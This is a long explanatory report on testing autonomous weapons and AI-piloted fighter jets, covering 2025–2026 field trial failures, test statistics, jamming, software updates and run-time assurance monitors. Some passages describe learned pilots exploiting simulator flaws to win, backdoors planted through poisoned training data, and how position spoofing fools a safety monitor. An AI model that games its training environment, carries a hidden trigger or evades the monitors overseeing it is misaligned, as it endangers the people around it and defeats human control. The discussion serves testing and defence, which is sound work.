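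People underneath are still at risk. Ignoring air resistance, a drone shot down at 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres per second takes about 14 seconds to fall and can travel 700 metres forward. Its warhead may explode on landing. An interceptor that misses also falls to the ground. A pilot could wait until the Shahed has passed a village, but software will do so only if its developers give it a map of populated areas and a rule for using it. Waiting also gives the Shahed more time to reach its target.

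The other danger is hitting friendly aircraft, and the calculation from Iraq applies with different numbers. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a Shahed. If 20 friendly aircraft a day fly through a Ukrainian region under heavy attack, it makes one such mistake every 50 days, while thousands of real targets appear in the same period. At a Gulf airport with 1,000 flights a day and no attack, the same software makes one mistake every day. A small interceptor cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, but helicopters and airliners coming in to land are slow enough for it to catch.

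Ukraine has offered its interceptors to Gulf states, so far without AI. A Gulf buyer would need different settings from Ukraine's, and probably a person to confirm every launch on quiet days, when nearly every alarm would be false.

The technology may not stay limited to empty targets. In the same exercise, Varenikova saw SkyFall's software lock onto a colleague who was playing a Russian soldier, then wait for the pilot to order it to strike or stand down. As with the Hornet, only the users' own rules require a person to confirm the strike.

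## US field tests of autonomous weapons in 2025

The Army learned how badly Patriot could misidentify friendly aircraft only after Patriot crews had killed three airmen. Armies prefer to find such faults in testing, and American tests in 2025 revealed many. Attack drones missed their targets in Alaska, more than a dozen unmanned boats stopped during a naval exercise, and two drones crashed in Florida. The defence company Anduril, whose products were involved in several of the incidents, said that test failures are a normal part of development. Whether that is a good answer depends partly on the number of tests, which companies and the Pentagon rarely publish.

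### The Artemis trial in Alaska

In 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon about $16 million to find a cheap attack drone that could fly far and keep working under jamming. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, took on the project and named it Artemis. According to DIU's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025), the drone had to take off from the ground, fly low over distances of 50 to 300 kilometres or more, and operate without satellite navigation and with an intermittent radio link.

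DIU chose four companies from 165 proposals. AV (formerly AeroVironment) and Dragoon offered American drones. Two American software companies, Swan and Auterion, each worked with a Ukrainian manufacturer and tested in Ukraine.

*Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) describes how drones from AV and Dragoon performed over four days in late June 2025 on a dirt range near Fort Wainwright. AV's Red Dragon launches from a rail and navigates without satellites. Dragoon's Sender takes off vertically. DIU wanted to see whether either drone could find and track a target and hit it fairly accurately while soldiers of the Army's 11th Airborne Division jammed its navigation and radio signals.

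On the second day, Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Sender flew past its target the same day, hit the ground and burst into flames. Both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end of the trial, but Albon gives no count of attempts and hits, so readers can't calculate a success rate for either.

Trent Emeneker, who managed the project, said it was too early to name a cause, because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) attributed the early problems to both jamming and immature technology. Five companies took part in the wider event, some with radios, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

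Investigators can often tell the possible causes apart from a good flight log, provided the test range also records the drone's actual position. If the drone's estimate of its position drifts once the jammer comes on, its navigation failed. If the position was right but the software marked the wrong object, recognition failed. If the software found the target and sent sensible commands that the aircraft did not follow, the fault was probably mechanical. Emeneker wanted to see the data before drawing conclusions, and the cause of both crashes is still not publicly known.

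The results are harder to interpret because much of the division's jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had little effect on modern control links, which can change frequency, so during the second day the soldiers concentrated on jamming satellite navigation and had more success.

The jamming should not have affected Red Dragon much, since AV built it to fly without satellite navigation. Its alternative navigation may have failed, its software may still have used satellite readings it should have ignored, or the fault may have had nothing to do with jamming. None of these explanations would be reassuring, because a modern army would use better jammers.

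### What became of Artemis

DIU doesn't buy weapons in quantity, so it needs one of the armed services to take over each project. Emeneker's team began pitching Artemis to programme offices in 2024 but had not succeeded by July 2025, and the results in Alaska were less persuasive than he had hoped.

The work in Ukraine went better. *Auterion successfully completes DIU project to deliver long range deep strike drone*, in Defense and Munitions, carries the company's announcement that government evaluators approved its drone after flights there. The flights covered launch, navigation with and without satellites, long-distance travel and the final attack. Auterion, which is selling the drone, gives a range of up to 1,600 kilometres, far more than DIU had asked for, but no hit rate.

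The US Army later chose both companies from the Alaska trial as suppliers. In March 2026 it ordered Red Dragons, ground stations, launchers and training for more than $17 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army buys Red Dragon long-range attack drones* (2026). It was unclear how much autonomy the Pentagon would let the Red Dragons use. The same month, the Army picked Dragoon and two other companies to supply its first long-range "launched effects", which are drones that carry sensors or weapons, according to Buchanan and Thovson (2026) in *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects*. They do not say whether Dragoon's product is Sender.

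Nine months is enough time to fix a lot of software, so the purchases may have been sensible. Neither account mentions Artemis or cites a later test under jamming, so the only evidence an outsider has is one bad week of tests in Alaska and two contracts.

### Boats, interceptors and falling drones

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 unmanned boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating many machines. The boats rejected their commands and went idle. Sailors towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idle boats at over a dozen.

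Stopping when a command makes no sense is a reasonable default for one boat on empty water, but a dozen drifting boats endanger every other vessel in the exercise. An enemy who learned how to trigger the same response could also halt the whole fleet. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

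Other companies' boats had accidents too. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report carried by TRT World, describes a July test off California in which one boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats were built by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and the separate software that steered them.

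In November an Altius, Anduril's winged drone for surveillance and attack, nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) into the ground after an aircraft released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled down in another test soon afterwards. Reuters based its account, *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, on an Air Force test summary and could not establish how many other Altius flights had failed.

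The table lists three more Anduril incidents. The company's Anvil interceptor, which knocks down other drones, caused a 22-acre (about nine-hectare) fire in Oregon. Fury is an unmanned jet, and Ghost X is a small reconnaissance helicopter.

| Test in 2025 | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dragon, Alaska, June | Could not find its target, hit a hill | Unknown: jamming, software or both |
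| Sender, Alaska, June | Missed its target and burned | Unknown: jamming, software or both |
| Boats running Lattice, May | Rejected commands and idled | Command software; sailors also blamed the company's guidance |
| Saronic and BlackSea boats, July | One stalled, the other hit it | Software, communication between programs, and people |
| BlackSea boat under tow | Accelerated and capsized the support boat | Software, communication between programs, and people |
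| Two Altius drones, Florida, November | Fell to the ground | Unknown |
| Anvil, Oregon, August | Crashed and started a fire | Unknown |
| Fury, California, August | Engine damage before a planned flight | Mechanical |
| Ghost X, Germany, January | Spun out of control and crashed | Mechanical: a rotor, according to Anduril |

Only the two drones in Alaska are known to have had trouble recognising a target. Several of the known faults arose where one company's product had to work with another's. A boat and its steering software can each pass their own tests even if they interpret the same command differently.

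### "We do fail … a lot"

Anduril answered the reports in a blog post, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company admitted that "we do fail … a lot". It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that reporters had picked out a few bad days. It compared a failed test to a Starship rocket blowing up on launch, and argued that soldiers are better off with an 85 percent solution today than a perfect one that arrives too late. It also suspected competitors of supplying the stories.

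The main argument is sound but limited. A test programme without failures is probably too easy, and builders can learn from a drone that crashes on a test range. The suspicion about competitors matters less, because the reports on the boats and the Altius drew on the Navy's and the Air Force's own documents.

But the argument applies better to a prototype than to a product. Before the crashes at Eglin, Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready, sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023 and begun deliveries to Taiwan. On the day of the Air Force test, the Pentagon announced another purchase of up to $50 million. The May exercise also endangered Navy vessels and sailors who had not agreed to take part in Anduril's development process.

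Anduril says that the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours and that one Army brigade flew the Ghost X nearly 400 times, but it doesn't say how many of those flights went wrong. The statement that the reported cases are a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests could be true whether ten or a thousand of those tests failed.

Shield AI's record shows how much the missing number can matter. The company defended its V-BAT drone by citing 18,000 flight hours since 2019. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) found more than 50 crashes in the past 18 months. Even if the V-BAT had flown all its hours in those 18 months, it would have averaged more than one crash every 360 hours. Because the hours date back to 2019, the actual rate must be higher.

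### What a number of trials can prove

Suppose a drone has the same chance p of failing on every launch. Its chance of completing n launches without a failure is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers ask how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, and by convention they call it surprising when its chance is below 5 percent. The limit is therefore the value of p at which

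(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The approximation improves as n grows, but it is far too high for very small n (for a single launch it gives an impossible 300 percent), so the table uses exact values for the first rows.

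| Launches without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent takes 300 launches with no failures, or about 475 with one. This gives a company a reason to treat a failure as a special case, fix it and restart the count. Restarting is legitimate if the fix removed the cause, but a company that restarts after every crash will report no failures however often its system crashes.

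Anduril's post mentions an Altius trial at a separate site, where a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew successfully two days later. Statistically, one successful flight rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. The engineers' diagnosis is stronger evidence, because finding and repairing a fault can justify more confidence than many flights by a machine nobody understands.

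Hit rates are uncertain when there are few trials. If a drone hits eight targets in ten, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. At a true rate of 44 percent, eight or more hits would occur in about one in 40 series of ten, and eight or fewer would be about equally rare at 97 percent. The range narrows to 71 to 87 percent with 80 hits in 100, and to 77 to 82 percent with 800 in 1,000.

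Comparing two drones takes even more trials. If two equally good drones each hit 65 percent of the time, their scores over ten trials each would differ by three or more hits about a quarter of the time. So if Red Dragon hit eight times in ten and Sender five (invented results), the difference could be chance, though most buyers would choose Red Dragon.

Every successful attack destroys the drone. If DIU had spent all $16 million on 300 launches of a single model, it could have paid about $53,000 for each, with nothing left for the other three companies. Few programmes will reach 300 trials this way. It would be unreasonable to demand that many for a cheap drone meant to substitute for a costly missile, and a buyer who accepts a 10 percent failure rate needs only 30 launches without a failure.

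### Why jamming spoils the arithmetic

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect the next. Flights under jamming usually meet neither condition.

Suppose a drone succeeds in 95 percent of flights without jamming and 30 percent with it. If testers jam 20 flights out of 100, they will record about 82 successes. If the enemy jams 80 out of 100, the same drone will succeed about 43 times. The drone has not changed and the testers counted correctly, but their average depended on how often they jammed it. Combat figures, including the hit rates published for Ukraine's guided drones, also depend on how much jamming the drones faced.

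Repeating a flight adds little evidence if the important condition stays the same. A drone that can withstand one jammer's frequencies will withstand them on every flight that afternoon. Twenty such successes are good evidence that the motors and launcher are reliable, but they predict the effect of a different jammer little better than one flight would. Once Russian crews have recovered a few drones and learned how they navigate, they can also choose the interference that works best against them, and earlier flights don't show how the drones would perform under it.

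Testers can measure each condition separately, but this takes many flights. Three kinds of jammer, two seasons and two kinds of target make 12 combinations, so 300 flights in each would total 3,600. Raising the jamming step by step until the drone fails takes fewer flights. The result is more useful to a commander than an average over unspecified conditions. If the drone holds its course at a jamming-to-signal ratio of 100 but loses its way at 1,000, the commander can estimate how close to a known jammer it can fly.

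Test sites that allow jamming are hard to find in the United States. Testers who want to jam satellite navigation or communications need approval under Pentagon, aviation and telecommunications rules, because airliners and nearby towns use the same signals. The best-equipped ranges are in high demand. Emeneker considered Ukraine the best place in the world to test but could not get the trial approved there, so remote Alaska was the compromise.

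The use of old jammers at Fort Wainwright was typical. Defense News cites a 2021 National Academies report that found most tests use outdated threat systems instead of modern ones that software can retune. The 11th Airborne Division and DIU have since held another jamming and counter-drone exercise near Fort Greely (Roth, 2025, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*). More exercises will give soldiers practice, but the results will apply in a war only to the extent that the jammers resemble the enemy's.

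### Testing again after every update

A software update can leave a tested drone partly untested. Anduril told Reuters that its teams send users software updates in real time, which is valuable when the enemy changes frequencies every few weeks. But if a company makes 50 test flights a week and updates the software every Friday, no version gets more than 50 test flights. Even if none of those flights failed, testers could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below about 6 percent. Combining the results from ten versions is justified only if the changes between them didn't affect the failure rate.

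Changing a colour on the operator's screen clearly requires no new test flights, but retraining the program that recognises tanks puts every earlier recognition result in doubt. Changes between these extremes are harder to judge. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that even an update to a sensor's own software can change the data enough to degrade a trained model. The model's code would be identical, and its developers might not know that anything had changed. Dirt on a lens or slow changes in a landscape can also degrade the model's performance.

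Engineers can check part of a software update without flying by running stored video from old flights through the new version and looking for objects that the old version found and the new one misses. This is quick and catches many mistakes, but it cannot fully test steering, because a drone's movements determine what its camera sees next. If the new software would have turned left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the camera would see. Simulators can generate the missing images, but then someone has to check the simulator against real flights.

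The National Academies advised the Air Force to test models on data the developers had held back from training, and then in realistic operations, where weather and terrain might reveal weaknesses. A model trained without examples from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them, and it can't be relied on to detect the problem.

Deliberate attacks need other methods. An enemy who can tamper with training data might plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in the image, then makes an error the enemy chose. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because testers can't try every pattern. The National Academies recommended tight control over access to the data, monitors that track the model's performance while it runs, and red teams of specialists who attack the system as an enemy would. Testers should plant a simulated backdoor, trigger it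 and check whether the monitors detect it.

That last piece of advice is most useful for software that changes often. A simple monitor that stays the same through many updates can build up a track record, which the model it monitors cannot. The committee also pointed out that ordinary hacking may be a larger risk than any attack aimed at the AI, so a tester who concentrates on printed patches and hidden triggers could overlook an unprotected network.

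### The Pentagon's test office

Companies want to sell their weapons and the armed services have usually asked for them, so both have reasons to see a test as a success. In 1983 Congress therefore created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reviews test plans for major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the office also evaluates whether testing of the weapons it oversees under realistic conditions, including enemy action, gives enough confidence that failures are unlikely and their consequences small.

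At the end of May 2025, a month before the Alaska trial, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. In his memo, he put the savings at more than $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes.

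There is some duplication, because each service has its own operational testers, but those testers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, so an outside check is still useful. The argument for speed is stronger for cheap drones than for Patriot, because a drone that waits three years for approval may be obsolete. But that argument would have supported moving the office's staff to fast, repeated software tests at least as well as it supported halving their number.

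The office, which federal law requires the Pentagon to have, continued to operate after the cut. It produced a report on the 2025 fiscal year that included specialised sections, such as the one on predicting the effects of jamming. The report is limited evidence of what the smaller staff can do in 2026, because eight of the twelve months it covers came before the cut.

Many of the newest weapons may not reach the office, because it concentrates on large programmes and a $17 million drone order is small by Pentagon standards. In July 2025 Hegseth also gave troops in the field more authority to test and buy small drones themselves. Soldiers are good judges of whether a drone is easy to launch and survives rain, but few units can spare 300 drones to measure a failure rate. Even the 11th Airborne Division, which has jamming specialists, had to run its tests with equipment from the Iraq war.

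## AI pilots in fighter jets and the safety software around them

The drones that crashed in Alaska and Florida in 2025 had nobody on board. AI has also flown fighter jets with people in the cockpit, and those crashes can't be accepted as a normal part of development. Two protections are a pilot who can switch the AI off and run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-checked program monitors a complex one and takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Run-time assurance works well for limits such as a minimum altitude, but it can't determine whether a target is lawful.

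### From a simulator to a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) set out to teach AI to dogfight, or fight another aircraft within sight. In 2020 an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, beat a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. A simulated jet can pass within a few metres of its opponent without consequence unless its developers add a penalty.

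DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in early December 2022 the developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the early flights are weak evidence about the final version.

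In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision unless one of them turned. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. This is decent evidence that the AI flew safely on those days, but weaker evidence that the pilots could have stopped a mistake, because 1.1 seconds is barely enough time to notice one and react.

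Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won the dogfights. The public accounts also don't say how many there were or how often the AI came close to breaking a safety rule. They support the claim that a pilot trained by machine learning can fly a real jet close to another one under test rules, but not that it fights better than a person. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was only the problem the team had to solve to start testing AI in the air. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet while the AI chased a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

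### What flew in 2025 and 2026

Sweden tested an AI pilot at longer range on 28 May and 3 June 2025, when an agent called Centaur, from the Munich company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. By the third flight its opponent was a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Centaur manoeuvred beyond visual range and signalled when to fire simulated weapons to the Gripen E's pilot, who could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025) credited Centaur with "human-level capabilities" in controlling the aircraft, but gave no results from the engagements.

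In April 2026 an AI agent flying the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but doesn't give the number of attempts or describe how hard the T-38 maneuvered to escape. Even if there were only 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10 percent.

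The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted several ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. By July 2026, an AI agent had controlled one of them in flight, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. Engineers added AI control without altering the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) plans to use the fleet to test several agents and, later, groups of aircraft. Its outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in modern war.

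The Air Force is already buying uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany crewed jets. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A, the Fury, in October. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that both companies received production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The test announcements don't explain how much of the flight software is learned, so it may have little in common with the agents on the X-62A.

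On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new high-performance design made for this aircraft. Neither account suggests that a pilot trained by machine learning was to blame. The aircraft type returned to flight after safety reviews and software changes.

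In July the YFQ-44A became the first of these aircraft to fire a missile, an AIM-120 with no explosive, at a computer-simulated target. The YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay in November (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Boeing's MQ-28, built for Australia, had launched an AIM-120 at a real target drone in December 2025 and has since dropped a bomb in California. Boeing did not disclose whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*.

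The Air Force's announcement of the July missile launch, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". It also quotes a general who says they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are consistent with New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, which reports that software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile. The last human decision was therefore the fire order, which needs a working radio link. The announcement doesn't list the parameters that a pilot can set.

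### How a simulator teaches bad habits

An AI pilot trained by machine learning gets most of its practice in simulation. Centaur trained by self-play, in which copies of an agent fight each other, and Helsing says it can collect decades of experience in 24 hours. If that means 20 years, the agent gains experience about 7,300 times faster than it would in real flight. That much simulated practice also gives it more opportunity to find and exploit flaws in the simulator.

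Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the aircraft senses into a command. The training program rewards whatever wins in the simulator, even when the win depends on a programming error. Suppose the simulated jet can turn at 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) at 200 metres per second, but the real one manages only 6 g at that speed. The simulated jet's turning radius is then 514 metres, while the real jet's is 689. Training would favour a policy that slows to 200 metres per second whenever it can, because the tighter turn wins in the simulator. In the air, the same move would leave the jet 175 metres wide of its simulated path, with an opponent behind it.

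Small random errors in a simulator don't cancel out, because training steers the policy away from errors that hurt it and towards errors that help it. Self-play doesn't expose the problem, since both copies of the policy fly in the same faulty simulator.

Engineers have several ways to look for such habits:

- They vary the simulator during training, so that each fight has slightly different drag, weight and control delays. A trick that depends on one exact setting then stops paying. The price is a more cautious policy, which may never use the jet's full performance.
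- They fly the finished policy in a second simulator that another team built. If it wins 95 percent of fights in the first and 60 percent in the second, the extra losses show where to look.
- They study wins that look odd to a pilot, such as a jet that always drifts to the same speed.
- They feed commands recorded in a real flight into the simulator and compare the two paths. Where the paths separate, the simulator is wrong.

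Test flights can also add real-world conditions one at a time. A real jet may first fly against a simulated opponent, which lets engineers check the flying before they add the problems of a sensor. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, real sensor data is often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy. An infrared sensor, for example, measures the direction of a hot engine well but its distance poorly, whereas a simulation can provide an opponent's exact position. The April 2026 intercepts used live sensors, but they did not test the AI against an enemy who uses decoys or flies in ways that no simulated opponent did.

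### A simple program that watches a complex one

Nobody can test a learned pilot in every situation, and the next update may change its behaviour. Run-time assurance avoids part of this problem by limiting what the pilot's mistakes can do. Many times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "steepen the dive".
2. A simple monitor predicts where the aircraft would go if it obeyed, and whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it within its limits afterwards.
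3. If the backup would still work, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it would not, a checked backup controller takes over and flies the manoeuvre, for example rolling the wings level and pulling up.
5. Once the aircraft is safely away from the limit, the learned controller gets control back.

F-16s already have a run time assurance system that prevents collisions with the ground. It monitors flights by human pilots, who may lose consciousness in hard turns. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites a standard practice for the method, published by the standards body ASTM International in 2021.

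Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. These can stay the same even if the AI pilot changes every week. But the backup relies on the aircraft's sensors and flight controls. A backup flying the YFQ-42A through the same autopilot, with the same wrong figure for weight, might well have crashed it too.

### Working out when to pull up

Suppose a jet must stay above a certain altitude, its floor, and is diving towards it. The monitor needs to know how much height a pull-up takes. If the speed stays constant, the loss is at most:

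height lost = v² (1 − cos θ) / (g (n − 1))

- v is the speed, here 250 metres per second.
- θ (theta) is the angle of the dive, here 30 degrees.
- g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
- n is the strength of the pull-up in g, here 5.

The formula treats the pull-up as part of a circle. One of the five g only holds the aircraft up, which leaves four to bend its path, and the circle has a radius of 1,593 metres. The jet has to fly 30 degrees of that circle to level out, and loses 213 metres. (The true figure is slightly lower, because in a dive gravity pulls partly along the path and less than one g goes into holding the jet up.)

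The backup takes time to start because the monitor has to compute, the control surfaces have to move and the jet may have to roll upright first. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, the jet loses 125 metres of height every second. A one-second delay therefore raises the total height lost from 213 to 338 metres, so the monitor must act by about 340 metres above the floor.

| Dive | Pull-up | Delay | Height needed |
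|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 5 g | 1 second | 338 m |
| 30 degrees | 5 g | 2 seconds | 463 m |
| 30 degrees | 3 g | 1 second | 552 m |
| 60 degrees | 5 g | 1 second | 1,013 m |

A monitor with no coding errors can still act too late if one of these numbers is wrong. If it is set for 5 g but a heavily loaded jet can pull only 3 g, it will start the pull-up at 340 metres instead of the 552 the jet needs, and the jet will sink about 210 metres below its floor.

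### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until the last moment has to pull up hard. Engineers can instead make the aircraft slow its approach to the limit gradually. If h is the margin to the limit (here the height above the floor) and a is a positive constant, the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −a h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink no faster than a times its current value. If a is 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 metres above the floor may descend at up to 100 metres per second, at 500 metres up to 50, and at 100 metres up to 10. The jet may always climb, but at the floor it may not descend at all. A jet that starts above the floor and always obeys the rule therefore never goes below it.

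The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can physically follow the rule. If *a* were 0.5, the rule would permit the 125-metre-per-second descent down to 250 metres. From there the jet would have to slow its descent by about 62 metres per second every second, but a 5 g pull-up achieves about 34. Designers have to choose a value of *a* that keeps the rule within the aircraft's limits, or build the backup manoeuvre into the definition of the margin.

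Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, took the second course and tested it on the X-62A. Their software keeps predicting what would happen if the backup, a level 180-degree turn, began now. It takes the smallest margin along that predicted path as h, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

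β (beta) sets how early the backup starts to take control. If β were 0.01 per metre (an invented value), the backup would have less than 1 percent of the control at a margin of 500 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. The pilot feels gradually increasing resistance instead of a sudden takeover.

In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, and in several deliberately tried to break the limits: an altitude floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres), a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a g-force range of 0.2 to 4 g. The jet stayed above the floor and inside the boundary each time. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the software's model simplifies how the real controls respond. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth. In some tests it lost speed quickly, which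 the software did not prevent because there was no limit on speed loss.

The results are encouraging, and a pilot who attacks the limits on purpose is a tougher test than one who flies normally. But a learned pilot might find combinations of commands that a person would not try, and these flights did not include one. The floor was also imaginary and far above the desert, so an overshoot would have cost nothing. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on their simplified model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. (Singletary runs a company that develops such software.)

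*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* lists keeping clear of other aircraft as future work for the X-62A, and describes earlier research on combining this with map boundaries as limited to theory and simulation. The safety margin is simply the distance between two jets minus a set minimum, but it is harder to predict than height above the ground because the other jet can also manoeuvre.

### Which limits on weapons fit an equation

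Altitude and separation suit this method because instruments measure them. The same approach can enforce some limits on a weapon, and here the backup is simpler. An aircraft has to keep flying, but a missile on its rail can stay there. Before each release, a monitor could check four margins:

| Limit | Margin that must not run out | Measurement needed | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Distance from the expected impact point to the boundary | Position | False or drifting position |
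| Time | Time left minus the missile's flight time | Clock | Clock set from a false signal |
| Altitude | Target's height minus the minimum | Height of the target | Radar error |
| Number of shots | Shots allowed minus shots fired | Counter | A restart that resets the counter |

As with the pull-up, the monitor has to act before the limit. If permission to attack ends at 14:10 and the missile flies for 60 seconds, the aircraft has to release it by 14:09. An aircraft well inside its area may fire a missile that lands outside it, so the area limit has to apply to the missile's path and point of impact. After launch, the monitor can do nothing unless the missile can turn away or destroy itself.

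These limits can prevent a great deal of harm. An aircraft that may fire two missiles within 20 minutes, inside a square ten kilometres wide, can hit at most two wrong targets, however badly its software misidentifies them. A minimum target height of 3,000 metres would rule out deliberate shots at cars, people and low-flying helicopters. But the limits don't help the software choose among the targets they allow it to attack.

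"This is a lawful target" can't go in the table because no instrument measures the things that make an attack lawful. Lawfulness depends on what people use a building for, whether a soldier is trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A developer could require the detector's score to exceed 0.9, and a monitor could enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule would only limit the detector's output, which can be just as high for the wrong object.

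Checking each target against an approved list is more useful because it stops software from adding its own targets. But run-time assurance can make a weapon follow people's decisions and can't correct those decisions, so this monitor would have allowed the missile strike on the school in Minab, which was on such a list.

### When the position is false

The area limit is the most valuable of the four limits for people nearby and the easiest for an enemy to attack. Suppose an aircraft is one kilometre east of its permitted area, and spoofing shifts its calculated position three kilometres west. The monitor then calculates that the aircraft is two kilometres inside the boundary and permits the attack. Testing would find no fault in the software, and the mathematical proof still holds, but only for the false position. If the weapon steers to coordinates using the same satellite signals, it may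 also miss by three kilometres.

A separate source of position can reveal the error. Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations, so it needs no outside signal. If it can drift by one kilometre an hour, the monitor has to accept a disagreement of 500 metres between the two positions as normal after 30 minutes. It would therefore miss an enemy gradually shifting the satellite position by 400 metres in that time.

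The monitor can allow for the undetected error by shrinking the permitted area. Trimming 500 metres from each side of a ten-kilometre square leaves 81 percent of it. After two hours without a reliable fix, the monitor would have to trim two kilometres from each side, leaving 36 percent. If the two positions disagree by more than the expected drift, the cautious rule is to hold fire. An enemy could then use a jammer or a crude false signal to stop the aircraft from firing, so an army under heavy jamming would have a strong reason to loosen the rule.

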